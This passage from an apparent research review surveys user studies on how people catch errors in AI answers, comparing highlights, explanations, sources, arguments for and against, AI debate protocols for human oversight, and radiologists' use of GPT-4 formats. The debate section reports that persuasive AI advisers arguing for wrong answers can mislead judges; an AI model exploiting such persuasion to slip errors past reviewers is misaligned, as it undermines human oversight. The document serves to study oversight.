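The scoring may have exaggerated the difference in bias. When someone ran out of time, Nguyen and colleagues recorded the verdict as "incorrect". Readers of plain text were slower, so they probably ran out of time more often, which would have raised both their detection rate and their false-alarm rate. Timeouts are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Even if one in ten plain-text verdicts on wrong answers was a timeout, and all the readers who timed out would otherwise have accepted the answer, the detection rate for plain text would still have been about 62%.

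Some of the wrong answers that people accepted suggest why the highlights failed. One question asked how many field goals an American football player had kicked in the fourth quarter. The passage mentioned three, but the model highlighted and counted only two. In another problem, someone with 90 yen wanted to put on a festival costing 420 yen, and a youth club had agreed to contribute 84 yen. The model highlighted the right facts but never subtracted the club's contribution, so it gave the shortfall as 330 yen instead of 246. In a third, the model multiplied 17 by 241 and got 4,100 instead of 4,097. Highlights show where a number came from, but not whether the model used every relevant fact or calculated correctly.

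Highlights raise accuracy by 5.7 points on correct answers and lower it by 17.4 points on wrong ones, so they raise overall accuracy only if fewer than about 25% of answers are wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong. Compared with plain text, highlights would prevent about 51 false alarms and let about 17 more errors through. They would then reduce total harm only if a missed error does less than about three times as much harm as a false alarm.

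Nguyen and colleagues estimate that highlights would raise people's accuracy by an average of 3.3 percentage points across 17 standard tests for language models. The estimate combines their user study results with the models' actual accuracy, which was above 80% on most of the tests. On a test of spatial reasoning where the models got only about half to three-quarters of the answers right, the estimate fell by about two points. They also warn that highlights could create a false sense of reliability in medicine, law and finance.

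### The flaws that readers miss

The uncounted field goal and the missing subtraction are both omissions. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) found that people notice omissions less often than other flaws. Each of 800 online workers saw one case: an image, a short description of a social situation, a model's step-by-step reasoning about it, and the model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The workers said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated how much they agreed with the verdict and trusted the system.

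Park and colleagues began with sound reasoning and planted one flaw in most of the cases. For an omission, they deleted a step the verdict depended on and hid the gap. For a contradiction, they rewrote a step to conflict with an earlier one. For a fabrication, they added a detail that appeared in neither the image nor the description. Two annotators examined a sample of 120 flawed cases and found the intended flaw in about 96% of them.

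The table gives the share of people who reported an error, split by whether the model's verdict matched the label in the collection of moral scenarios that Park and colleagues used.

| Reasoning | All cases | Verdict matched the label | Verdict contradicted the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound (false alarms) | 15.5% | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 39.4% | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% |
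| Fabrication | 66.3% | 51% | 78% |

Across all cases, d′ works out to about 0.75 for omissions, 1.51 for contradictions and 1.44 for fabrications. A contradiction or an invented detail is in the text for the reader to check, but to notice an omission, such as the missing check on cuisine in the Chateau West steps, the reader has to know what should have been there.

Some of these omissions may not have looked like errors. Park and colleagues point out that people may have considered the missing premise too obvious to mention, which is a normal way to read an argument. Every worker saw step-by-step reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show whether the steps made omissions harder to spot than a paragraph would have.

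The columns on the right show how strongly the verdict affected people's view of the reasoning. When the verdict contradicted the label, and so probably their own judgment too, people reported more flaws of every kind and raised nearly seven times as many false alarms. Sensitivity fell from a d′ of about 1.9 to 1.5 for contradictions and from about 1.3 to 0.6 for omissions, so the higher detection rates came from a greater readiness to find fault. People seem to have inferred bad reasoning from a verdict they disliked, and that habit gives little protection against a plausible verdict backed by a bad argument.

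Missing a flaw also left people's reliance intact. Workers who reported an error in flawed reasoning gave the verdict an average agreement rating of 3.3 out of 7, and the system a trust rating of 2.0. Those who missed the flaw gave ratings of 4.1 and 3.1, close to the ratings for sound reasoning. In 27.5% of omission cases, the person missed the flaw and also expressed high agreement or trust, compared with 14.5% for contradictions and 13.0% for fabrications. (An appendix gives higher figures for omissions, between 35% and 42%, so the exact share is uncertain.)

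Park and colleagues also varied how sure the reasoning sounded. Hedged versions used words such as "might" and "seems", and confident ones used words such as "definitely" and "obvious". People reported an error in 50.4% of hedged cases, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones, while their agreement and trust barely changed. A template that required firm, declarative statements could therefore discourage scrutiny. However, these averages include cases with sound reasoning, so confident wording may have reduced all error reports, including false alarms, rather than making real flaws harder to see.

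Language models had the same weakness when Park and colleagues asked six of them to find the flaws. Asked in general terms whether the reasoning contained an error, a model caught 31% of omissions. Given definitions of the three kinds of flaw, it caught 79%, and its false-alarm rate stayed at 20%. Asked specifically to look for a missing premise, it caught 90% but also flagged half of the sound cases. In signal detection terms, the definitions raised d′ from about 0.3 to 1.6, while the more specific instruction gave a d′ of about 1.3 and a much lower threshold for reporting a flaw. A template could give human reviewers similar definitions, though Park and colleagues tested them only on models. Reviewers need help with omissions because these were also the most common flaw in the reasoning that the six models produced themselves.

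### Explanations, sources and visible contradictions

The experiments above gave every participant some form of reasoning. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, instead compared answers with and without an explanation. They asked 308 American adults eight factual questions each and showed them answers from a fictional AI system called Theta, which was right half the time. Theta gave an answer alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three clickable sources, or with both. ChatGPT wrote the explanations, and the sources came from the AI search engine Perplexity.

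Kim and colleagues made the questions hard by keeping only those that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so the wrong answer usually seemed more plausible than the right one. Each question had two possible answers, so disagreeing with Theta amounted to rejecting its answer. The d′ and c values here are again rough calculations from group averages.

| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | d′ | c |
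|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% | 32.8% | −0.33 | 0.61 |
| Explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% | −0.17 | 0.86 |
| Sources | 31.8% | 26.6% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 23.1% | 20.1% | 0.10 | 0.79 |

The negative values of d′ mean that people rejected Theta's correct answers more often than its wrong ones, as expected with questions chosen to mislead. An explanation mainly affected c, which rose from 0.61 to 0.86, meaning that people became more likely to accept Theta's answers whether they were right or wrong. Sources raised d′ by about half a point and left c almost unchanged. With sources, people accepted more correct answers and fewer wrong ones, and agreement with the wrong answers fell from 78.2% to 68.2%.

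Adding an explanation to an answer with sources lowered the detection rate from 31.8% to 23.1%, close to the rate for an answer with neither. Explanations also made people more confident when Theta was wrong. Without sources, an explanation raised their average confidence from 4.9 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale, while the share who answered correctly fell from 21.8% to 17.2%. The explanations were ordinary paragraphs, so the experiment doesn't test a template. But it does show that unstructured reasons made people more compliant, an effect that a recommend-and-justify format has to overcome.

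Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but did not open them. Part of that gap may reflect other differences between people who check sources and people who don't. The sources in the study were real, relevant and mostly accurate, and Kim and colleagues note that the sources AI systems supply often are not.

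Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta put Brazil's share of South America's population at more than two-thirds, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers that came with a self-contradictory explanation and 83.3% of those with a consistent one. Kim and colleagues did not plant these contradictions, so the three questions may have differed from the other nine in other ways.

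The contradictions were easy to find in such short texts, yet most people still accepted the answers. Park and colleagues' workers noticed about 69% of contradictions, but they were asked directly about errors in the reasoning, and Kim and colleagues' participants were not. The tasks were too different for a close comparison, but the gap suggests that it matters whether a form includes the question "Is there an error in this reasoning?" or only "Do you accept this answer?"

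### Why the diagram helped and the highlights did harm

Colour alone can't be the reason, because Zhou and colleagues' newer formats also used matching colours on similar mathematics problems, and the students who used those formats caught more errors than those who read ordinary text.

A more likely explanation is that the formats make different things easy to check. The diagram connects each quantity to the calculation that uses it and to the result, so a reader can follow the solution through the steps where most of the errors occurred. The highlights connect a statement to the question. When a fact is quoted correctly and the mistake comes later, as in the festival problem, the highlight confirms the part that was already right. This also fits Kim and colleagues' results, in which sources gave people something to compare the answer with, while an explanation mostly gave them more reasons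 to believe it.

The task may also have mattered. Zhou and colleagues' students had to find and name the faulty step to reject a solution, and a clearer layout made that easier. Nguyen and colleagues' students only had to choose "correct" or "incorrect", so they could accept an answer simply because the layout made it look well supported. The decision times are consistent with this: highlights cut about 15 seconds from each decision, while the diagram's reduction of about seven seconds was not significant. Making checks easier should help people who still carry them out, but the students who decided faster with highlights may have skipped some.

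Other differences between the two experiments could have contributed. Nine out of ten solutions were wrong in the first and five out of ten in the second, and students who keep finding mistakes may look harder for the next one. The planted errors may also have been easier to spot than mistakes that models made on their own.

*eTracer* (2026) tested the highlighting problem more directly. Thirty people checked a language model's statements against a source document. In one condition, clicking on a statement highlighted the supporting sentences in green. In another, it also highlighted contradicting sentences in red. With green highlights alone, people did well on statements that the source fully supported and badly on those that it also contradicted, much like the students who saw highlighted reasoning. Adding red highlights more than doubled accuracy on the contradicted statements, to 51.9%,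 and also improved accuracy on the supported ones.

*HANSEL* (2026) also showed people selected evidence, but found no sign of the trade-off that highlights produced. Its tool gives people interactive evidence for checking the work of web agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on websites. People gave the right answer more often with the tool than without it, both when the agent was wrong (67.9% compared with 60.7%) and when it was right (96.4% compared with 89.3%). The overall difference was not statistically significant, so the tool may not improve accuracy at all.

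The amount of evidence can matter as much as its layout. In *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026), people checked claims using either a fixed selection of sentences or a ranked list that they could read for as long as they needed. They succeeded 94% of the time with the list and 74% with the selection, which often left out something they needed to reach a verdict. They read only 2.5 sentences of the list on average, so being able to continue added little reading.

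The quality of selected evidence depends on who or what selects it. The red and green highlights in *eTracer*'s user study came from human annotations, not from a model. A model that overlooks the third field goal when counting field goals will probably overlook it again when choosing what to mark in red.

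## Experiments that set one-sided reasons against reasons for and against

In the *eTracer* study, people judged statements better when they saw contradicting as well as supporting evidence. The for-and-against format applies the same idea to a choice between whole answers. It has produced one large gain, in an experiment on illegal social media posts, but a similar format for checking facts mostly made people more suspicious. Experiments in which people judge a debate help explain the difference.

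### Reporting illegal posts

European Union law requires online platforms to let users report illegal content and give their reasons. Sekwenz and colleagues built a mock social network where 450 people in Germany reported posts this way. Each person saw twelve posts, ten harmless and two illegal. The two illegal posts were variations on one case, such as an offer of prescription drugs or a call to burn down offices. To report a post, people had to choose the legal provision it broke and explain their choice.

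One group of 150 worked without AI help, another saw a single highlighted provision with its rationale, and the third saw arguments for and against the candidate provisions, with none highlighted. In both AI groups, the AI was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other. When the single-suggestion interface highlighted a wrong provision, the for-and-against interface gave the stronger arguments for that provision.

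| | Single suggestion | For and against |
|---|---|---|
| Right provision chosen when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Right provision chosen when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The 28-point gain when the AI was wrong is far too large to be due to chance. The 4.7-point loss when it was right could easily be due to chance, since the data fit anything from a loss of about 13 points to a gain of about 4. The evidence that giving reasons for and against took longer is borderline.

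People who rejected the AI's wrong provision could still choose another wrong one, so 46% and 74% are minimum detection rates. If these are close to the true rates, sensitivity (d′) rose from about 1.0 to 1.6, and response bias (c) fell from about 0.6 to 0.1. People with the for-and-against format were less inclined to accept the provision the AI favoured and probably better at recognising when it was wrong.

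The format did not help people justify their choices. Two trained coders rated the reasons people wrote on four five-point scales, including how well they covered the legal elements of the offence. Ratings for the two AI formats differed by at most 0.07 points on any scale, and neither format led to reliably higher ratings than no AI.

### The break-even error rate

Which format produces more right answers overall depends on how often the AI is wrong. If e is that share, for-and-against does better when

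e × 28.0 > (1 − e) × 4.7

People would choose the right provision more often with reasons for and against than with a single suggestion once the AI is wrong in more than about 14% of cases. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, they would choose correctly in about 85% of cases with a single suggestion and 82% with reasons for and against. If it is wrong 30% of the time, the figures would be about 75% and 80%.

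The 14% threshold is only a rough guide. If giving reasons for and against doesn't lower accuracy when the AI is right, it leads to better decisions at any error rate. If it lowers accuracy by 13 points in those cases, the threshold rises to about 32%. If wrongly following the AI did three times as much harm as wrongly departing from it, the 14% threshold would fall to about 5%.

### Plausible and irrelevant mistakes

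Sekwenz and colleagues gave the AI three kinds of mistake. For a post that incited hatred, a near miss would be the provision on incitement to crime, an overbroad suggestion would be the one on defaming religions, and an irrelevant suggestion would be the one on forging data. They report odds ratios for each kind. Combined with the overall scores and the group sizes, these imply roughly the following accuracy:

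| The AI's mistake | Single suggestion | For and against |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss | 23% | 76% |
| Overbroad | 44% | 78% |
| Irrelevant | 75% | 70% |

These estimates leave out small adjustments for the legal case. Sekwenz and colleagues write that giving reasons for and against had an advantage over one-sided reasons with every kind of mistake, but their odds ratios imply little or no advantage when the suggestion was irrelevant. People could already see that a law on forged data had nothing to do with a hateful post.

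The break-even rate therefore depends on the kind of mistakes the AI makes. If they were all near misses, reasons for and against would do better than one-sided reasons once the AI's error rate reached about 8%. If they were all irrelevant suggestions, reasons for and against might never do better. Near misses are probably the more important case, because a capable AI rarely suggests something absurd.

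Choosing a better provision didn't lead people to choose milder punishments. When the AI's suggestion was overbroad, 92% of people shown reasons for and against chose a severe action, such as removing the post or suspending the account, compared with 82% of people shown a single suggestion. That difference could be due to chance.

### Preselection, exclusions and other weaknesses

The interface that gave one-sided reasons also highlighted a provision as the answer, while the one that gave arguments for and against did not. A highlighted answer can anchor people whatever reasons come with it. No group saw a highlighted provision together with arguments for and against it, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the highlighting from the effect of the arguments.

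Benk and Miller's word-puzzle experiment comes closer to separating them. Compared with having no AI, people's threshold for saying a theme was present fell by 0.19 with a recommendation alone, by 0.34 with a recommendation and an explanation, and by 0.21 with a recommendation and tools for exploring other interpretations. The tools alone lowered it by 0.09, which was not significant. Offering alternatives therefore did little to offset the effect of a recommendation. Much of the gain in the illegal-posts experiment may likewise have come from removing the highlight, though the word puzzle is only indirect evidence of that.

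Each person in the illegal-posts experiment also saw only one AI mistake, so the result can't show how people would behave after fifty correct suggestions in a row, when they might stop reading the arguments. The two illegal posts came from the same case. Although the website stopped people from going back to compare posts, someone who remembered correct advice on one could reuse the answer on the other. Such reuse may have raised accuracy in both groups.

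The evidence on false alarms is also incomplete. Sekwenz and colleagues recruited 489 people and kept 450, after removing some for technical problems and others for reporting harmless posts. Elsewhere they describe removing people who reported harmless posts as an extra check on the results, so it is unclear how many of these people remain in the main analysis. If one format made people more likely to report harmless posts, removing them would hide that effect.

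The accuracy tests compare the two AI groups with each other but not with the unaided group. They show that giving reasons for and against limits the harm a wrong suggestion can do, but they don't show that people do better with this format than without AI.

### Arguments for and against a factual claim

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested two-sided explanations on 80 online workers. Each worker judged 20 claims, half of them true, from a collection that people had written to fool fact-checkers. Some workers saw one ChatGPT explanation of why a claim was true or false. Others saw two side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false, with no overall verdict. The remaining groups saw ten Wikipedia passages, passages plus a single explanation, or the claim alone.

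ChatGPT's single explanation gave the correct verdict on 78% of the claims. The table shows how each group did on those claims and on the other 22%. "Rejecting" ChatGPT's verdict means giving the opposite answer, even in groups that never saw the verdict. The d′ and c values are rough calculations from group averages.

| What people saw | Right when ChatGPT was wrong | Right when ChatGPT was right | d′ | c |
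|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 49% | 61% | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Single explanation | 35% | 87% | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Explanations for and against | 56% | 73% | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| Wikipedia passages | 54% | 79% | 0.91 | 0.35 |
| Passages and single explanation | 43% | 87% | 0.95 | 0.65 |

The two-sided format raised accuracy by 21 points when ChatGPT was wrong and lowered it by 14 points when ChatGPT was right. Both differences were significant. But d′ was almost the same in the two groups, so the two-sided format made people less inclined to side with ChatGPT but no better at telling when it was wrong. On these figures, two-sided explanations produce more right answers only if the AI is wrong in more than 40% of cases. At ChatGPT's actual error rate of 22%, accuracy would be about six points higher with the single explanation.

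The loss was larger than in the illegal-posts experiment partly because ChatGPT could argue well for false claims. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history for wins, when he ranked fifth. ChatGPT's supporting explanation repeated that he was third. The opposing explanation gave the correct rank, but readers had no source for checking which was right. In the illegal-posts experiment, someone reporting a post could compare each argument with the post itself.

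In their comments, people most often said they had chosen the side with the stronger argument (42%). Another 27% of comments described cases where both explanations supported the same answer, although ChatGPT had instructions to argue opposite sides. An argument that is weak or fails to support its assigned side can therefore be a useful clue, but a more capable or more compliant model might not produce such arguments.

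People did about as well with passages alone as with two-sided explanations when ChatGPT was wrong and slightly better when it was right, but neither difference was significant. They spent about two and a half minutes on each claim with passages, though, compared with one minute with only a single explanation.

### Debates with human judges

Neither of Si and colleagues' two explanations included a response to the other. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, each can attack the other's argument, and a person, called the judge, picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The proposal assumes that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly.

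In two 2022 papers, Parrish and colleagues reported early tests in which neither one nor two turns of argument helped human judges answer hard reading-comprehension questions. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes these tests as short debates without full access to the information.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had more success with longer debates. Each judge had to choose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story that they couldn't read. Two debaters who could read it argued for opposite answers. The debaters, many of whom belonged to a university debating team, could reveal short passages, which the website marked as genuine quotations. The judge could ask questions and decided when to end the debate.

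Judges were right in 84% of these debates and in 74% of sessions with a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Single advisers who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge in 40% of their sessions. In about half of all mistakes with a single adviser, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of an adviser defending the wrong answer. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to reveal that evidence.

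Debate had no advantage over a single adviser when GPT-4 made the arguments. Judges were right 78% of the time with two GPT-4 debaters and 80% with one adviser. GPT-4 quoted far less of the story than people did, often repeated quotations and was bad at defending wrong answers.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got a better result from AI debaters. They generated 16 versions of each argument with a newer version of GPT-4 and used the one that another model rated most persuasive. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after hearing a single adviser and 60% with no help. Both formats had the same 900-word limit, so a difference in length does not explain the debate's advantage. However, Khan and colleagues had trained 30 judges and kept the 21 who performed best on measures such as agreement with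 other judges, so ordinary reviewers might do worse.

In a further test with language models as judges, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, but more persuasive single advisers led to less accurate ones. A developer who selects explanations for a recommend-and-justify template because readers find them convincing could therefore make errors harder to catch.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

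These reading tasks used invented stories, so the judges had no prior opinions about them. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested a harder subject, factual claims about COVID-19, on 34 people with mainstream views on the disease and 34 sceptics. The debaters and the single adviser were all versions of GPT-4o. They argued over three rounds and cited reference sources.

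Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser left it almost unchanged (61.4% before and 60.0% after). The difference was clearest for people with mainstream views. They went from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser and 8.6% of debates. For sceptics, debate's advantage over a single adviser was under five points and not significant.

Carro and colleagues tested debate on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as "mirror life". They used a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.5, and each person judged only one debate. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a session with a single adviser.

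The rise after debate was statistically significant, but the evidence that debate works better than a single adviser is weaker than it looks. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. Judging from the percentages, the groups had about 92 and 80 people. With groups that small, chance could easily explain both the nine-point gap between the final scores and the difference between 57.6% and the 50% expected from guessing.

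### Why some debates helped

The table compares the experiments that tested debate against a single adviser.

| Experiment | Who argued | Evidence for the judge | Rounds of debate | Right with single adviser | Right with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | Verified quotations | 2.7 on average | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | Verified quotations, but fewer | 3.8 on average | 80% | 78% |
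| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Verified quotations | 3 | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | Cited sources | 3 | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Arguments from the model's own knowledge | 3 | 49% | 58% |

Verified quotations probably matter a great deal. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater defending the wrong answer could invent a different version of the story, and a judge who couldn't read the original would have no way to know. Si and colleagues' readers faced this problem with the claim about Joe Torre. The choice of quotations matters too. In Khan and colleagues' debates, judges most often went wrong because the debater with the right answer had argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations.

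Extra turns help by letting each side answer the other. In the study by Michael and colleagues, a quarter of the judges' wrong decisions came in debates they had stopped after one round, before either side could reply. Khan and colleagues found that judges were equally accurate whether they asked questions during the debate or only read the finished transcript. A written template could therefore include a rebuttal to each argument without a live conversation.

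Debate may help reviewers less when they can open the source themselves, as many can. The judges in the two story experiments couldn't read the text, so they depended on what the debaters chose to reveal. In Si and colleagues' experiment, passages alone served people at least as well as arguments for and against, and Kim and colleagues found that clickable sources improved sensitivity. People still have to use the evidence they are given, however. In a fact-checking study, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who said they relied less on the AI made more use of the evidence passages.

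Even one-sided reasons can help when the reader has everything needed to check an answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested explanations on questions from the LSAT, an American law school entrance exam that tests reasoning. With the AI's answer alone, people recovered from 27.5% of its mistakes and accepted 62.5% of its correct answers. With an explanation written by a language model, those figures were 47.5% and 89.2%. This fits Fok and Weld's argument about verification, since a reader can check each step of the explanation against the question.

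These comparisons are only suggestive, because the experiments differed in their subjects, debaters and judges as well as in turns and quotations, and none varied all of these features separately.

### When the adviser is usually right

In the debate experiments, the single adviser argued for the wrong answer about half the time. Few organisations would deploy an AI that unreliable. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of human oversight and stresses how hard it is to help judges who know that an AI is usually right.

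Rahman and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how debate would compare with a more reliable single adviser. People gave the right answer in about 84% of sessions when the single adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong, compared with 70% overall with debate. If these figures stayed the same at other error rates, debate would produce more right answers than the single adviser when the adviser was wrong more than about 30% of the time. This threshold lies between those for illegal posts (14%) and fact-checking (40%).

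Based on the figures from all three experiments, people using an AI that is wrong in one case out of twenty would give more right answers overall with one-sided advice than with reasons for and against, but they would also accept more of the AI's mistakes. They could accept even more than the experiments suggest, because they may check the AI's answer less carefully after seeing it succeed nineteen times.

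## Experiments with clinicians

Most of the reviewers in the experiments above were students or online workers without expertise in the subject. Clinicians often have information that the AI lacks, so a good format could help them catch errors that a lay reader would accept. Spitzer and colleagues tested this by giving radiologists the same patient cases with different kinds of explanation. Those who read step-by-step explanations made the most accurate diagnoses, but the detailed figures suggest that they were no better at catching the AI's mistakes than those who read a plain answer.

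### Steps, lists and plain answers

In late 2025, Spitzer and colleagues recruited 101 radiologists in the United States with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and one or two CT or MRI scans. The cases came from a picture quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Of the radiologists, 24 worked without AI, 24 read a plain answer from GPT-4, 30 read a ranked list of five diagnoses and 23 read a step-by-step explanation.

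| Steps compared with | Gain in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 12.2 points | 5.3 to 19.2 |
| Plain answer | 7.2 points | 0.3 to 14.2 |
| Ranked list | 9.7 points | 3.2 to 16.3 |

Radiologists were 5.0 points more accurate with the plain answer than with no AI, and 2.5 points more accurate with the ranked list, but either gain could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists. Those who read the steps would have scored higher, at 80%, if they had copied all of GPT-4's diagnoses.

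Spitzer and colleagues argue that showing the machine's reasoning in steps helps physicians judge it, so that they follow good advice and override bad advice. As evidence, they report how often the radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4. For the ranked list, they count only agreement with the top diagnosis.

| GPT-4's output | Plain answer | Ranked list | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and explanation both right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
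| Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Diagnosis wrong, explanation right | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
| Diagnosis and explanation both wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

When the diagnosis and the explanation were both wrong, people who read the steps followed GPT-4 about as often as people who read the plain answer (30.4% and 30.6%), so both groups caught about 70% of these errors. The steps appear to help people catch mistakes only when compared with the ranked list.

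### Where the gain from steps came from

The agreement counts here are approximate, worked out from the percentages. GPT-4's plain answer was right in 15 of the 20 cases, and the 24 radiologists who read it agreed with a right diagnosis in about 320 of 480 decisions (67%). Its answer with steps was right in 16 cases, and the 23 radiologists who read it agreed with a right diagnosis in about 340 of 460 decisions (74%). The gap of about 7.2 points accounts for all of the reported advantage over the plain answer.

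The steps' seven-point advantage over the plain answer came from the cases that GPT-4 got right. About four and a half points arose because GPT-4 was right more often when it wrote steps, and the rest because radiologists accepted slightly more of its correct diagnoses. Sensitivity (d′) works out to about 1.8 for the plain answer and 1.9 for the steps, but that difference means little because only five plain answers and four sets of steps were wrong.

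Rejecting a wrong diagnosis was also much easier than finding the right one. On the four cases that GPT-4 got wrong, the group that read the steps rejected its answer about 70% of the time but gave the right diagnosis less than a third of the time. The second figure follows from the group's overall score, which was below 80%, with about 74 points coming from cases where GPT-4's advice was correct.

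Whether the explanation was right made little difference to how often these radiologists agreed with a correct diagnosis. They agreed 90.8% of the time when the explanation was right and 94.0% when it was wrong. They may have noticed the flaws and known that the diagnosis was correct anyway, but the figures don't show that they used the explanation's steps to decide how much to trust the diagnosis.

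### Adjusting for GPT-4's accuracy

Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the format from GPT-4's accuracy in two ways. One was a statistical model that accounted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was right. In that model, the odds of a correct diagnosis were about 1.7 times as high with steps as with the plain answer, and 2.8 times as high as with the ranked list. But the model treats all wrong answers alike, though some are much easier to recognise than others. GPT-4 also got different patients wrong in different formats. Its top-ranked diagnosis was wrong in seven cases and its steps in four, so in at least three cases the clinicians who saw the ranked list had an error to catch and those who saw the steps did not.

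A separate analysis adjusted for how long the radiologists took, how long their answers were and how much text GPT-4 gave them, but not for GPT-4's accuracy. The steps' advantage over no AI shrank from 12.2 points to 4.6, and their advantage over the plain answer shrank to 2.5. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from reading more or thinking for longer. But a format works partly by changing how much people read and how long they think, so the adjustment may also remove some of the format's effect.

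The other method of accounting for GPT-4's accuracy gives the cleanest comparison. It includes only cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format.

| Help received | Accuracy on the matched cases |
|---|---|
| No AI | 77.6% |
| Plain answer | 89.6% |
| Ranked list | 95.8% |
| Steps | 94.0% |

On these cases the steps had no significant advantage, and the ranked list did at least as well. Spitzer and colleagues point out that this method leaves out the cases where support made the most difference. Their sentence reporting these figures is garbled and gives two values for the plain answer, 77.6% and 89.6%. The second is probably right, because 77.6% is also the value for the group without AI.

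The matched cases probably leave out every GPT-4 error too. The four percentages are consistent with a set of eight cases. If GPT-4 had been wrong in even one of them, the ranked-list group, which followed most of its wrong answers, could hardly have reached 95.8%. The matched cases therefore suggest that all three formats help when the advice is right, but they can't show which one helps people notice when it is wrong.

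### An example of each format

One of the 20 patients was a 59-year-old woman with a painful, inflamed right eye that had been blind for years. Scans showed a mass in the eye socket and more masses in the liver, lymph nodes and spine. Surgeons had removed the eye, partly to obtain tissue for a diagnosis. The right answer was uveal melanoma, a cancer that starts inside the eye.

GPT-4's "steps" began with the conclusion that she probably had melanoma of the eye that had spread, followed by six points under headings and then the conclusion again. This is a recommend-and-justify format with labelled parts, and most of the points repeat the case description. Under the heading "Pathological Confirmation", GPT-4 wrote only that surgeons removed the eye and that they often do so for severe melanoma. The case description contains no laboratory result, so the heading implies a check that nobody made,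 as in the numbered Chateau West explanation.

The plain answer also included some justification, since it gave the findings that pointed to cancer before suggesting that the cancer had started in the right eye. The experiment therefore compared a short justification with a longer one organized under headings, which may be why the two groups caught errors at similar rates. The figures for wrong diagnoses don't support the warning, in a press release from LMU Klinikum (2026), the Munich hospital where some of the researchers work, that short answers can make physicians too confident in an AI's suggestions.

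### Why radiologists followed the ranked list

The ranked list for the same patient put metastatic carcinoma first, meaning a cancer that had spread to the eye from elsewhere. Melanoma was not among its five diagnoses. The top diagnosis was a near miss because the patient did have a cancer that had spread. People found this kind of mistake hardest to reject in Sekwenz and colleagues' experiment on illegal posts. If the list's other errors were similar, radiologists may have accepted them because they were plausible, regardless of the format.

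Spitzer and colleagues counted a radiologist as following GPT-4 whenever the two diagnoses matched. Some radiologists might have made the same mistakes without help, so the 80.0% figure doesn't measure how much the list influenced them. A fairer measure would subtract how often the group without AI gave the same wrong answer.

Even so, the difference between 80% and 30% is large, and the format may well explain part of it. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five makes people less likely to think of anything that isn't on it, much as the shortened fault tree did. This can account for at most four of the seven cases in which the top diagnosis was wrong, because in the other three the right diagnosis was second on the list. The last three entries never included a right diagnosis that was missing from the first two, so a list of two would have covered just as many cases with much less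 to read.

A ranked list may be more useful for widening a search than for choosing an answer. In *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023), 20 clinicians wrote lists of possible diagnoses for 302 difficult cases. Clinicians with search engines and standard references wrote more comprehensive lists if they also had a language model. The model alone included the right diagnosis among its ten suggestions 59.1% of the time, compared with 33.6% for unaided clinicians. A clinician deciding which tests to order may benefit from a longer list even if its first entry is wrong, but Spitzer and colleagues' radiologists had to choose one diagnosis.

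### Heatmaps that reveal a bad reason

Earlier studies of medical images mostly used heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the AI. A heatmap should help if it shows that the AI relied on something irrelevant. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this idea. They asked 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants why patients were in respiratory failure. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition.

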